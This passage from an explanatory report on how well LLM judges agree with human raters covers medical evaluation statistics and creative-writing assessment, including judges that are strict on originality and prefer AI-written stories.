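Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians disagreed in 38.5 percent of cases in the lowest quality group, where fewer than half of the labels were "met", and in only 1.9 percent where over 94 percent were. Most of this difference is automatic, because there can't be many disagreements when nearly every label is "met", so it is little evidence that good answers are much easier to agree on. When the researchers measured quality without each case's own labels, quality explained only about 3 percent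 of the variation in disagreement. The analysis covers only physicians, so it doesn't show how LLM judges' agreement changes with quality.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies and summarized how well LLM judges agreed with human ratings in those with comparable figures. They do not break the results down by the quality of the text being judged.

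| Statistic | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Agreement was generally higher on narrow tasks with clear criteria than on open-ended ones such as counseling. The figures also depend on what counts as agreement. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but the majority only 51 percent. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when researchers had altered them. A judge with high agreement on ordinary material may therefore still miss plausible mistakes.

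### Creative writing

LLM judges can't check a story against a correct answer, and they may fail to recognize good work. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested LLM judging on 150 story plots classed as creative and 150 classed as uncreative. A plot passed if the LLM gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the creative plots passed (a true positive rate of 2 percent), and none of the uncreative ones did (a true negative rate of 100 percent). This is the opposite of the leniency common in other tasks. A lower pass mark might have worked better, since the judge tended to rate plots as unoriginal.

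LLM judges may also favor AI writing over human writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge strongly preferred AI-written stories, and its scores differed significantly from human ratings on all 11 aspects of creativity. The preference may reflect a familiar style more than the quality of the stories.

Professional writers and crowd workers can also prefer different writing. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compares an LLM's scores for passages with both groups' preferences. The LLM's novelty scores predicted both groups' preferences, but its scores for how well expressions worked in context predicted only the crowd workers' preferences. An LLM judge that agrees well with crowd workers may therefore be a poor substitute for a professional editor.
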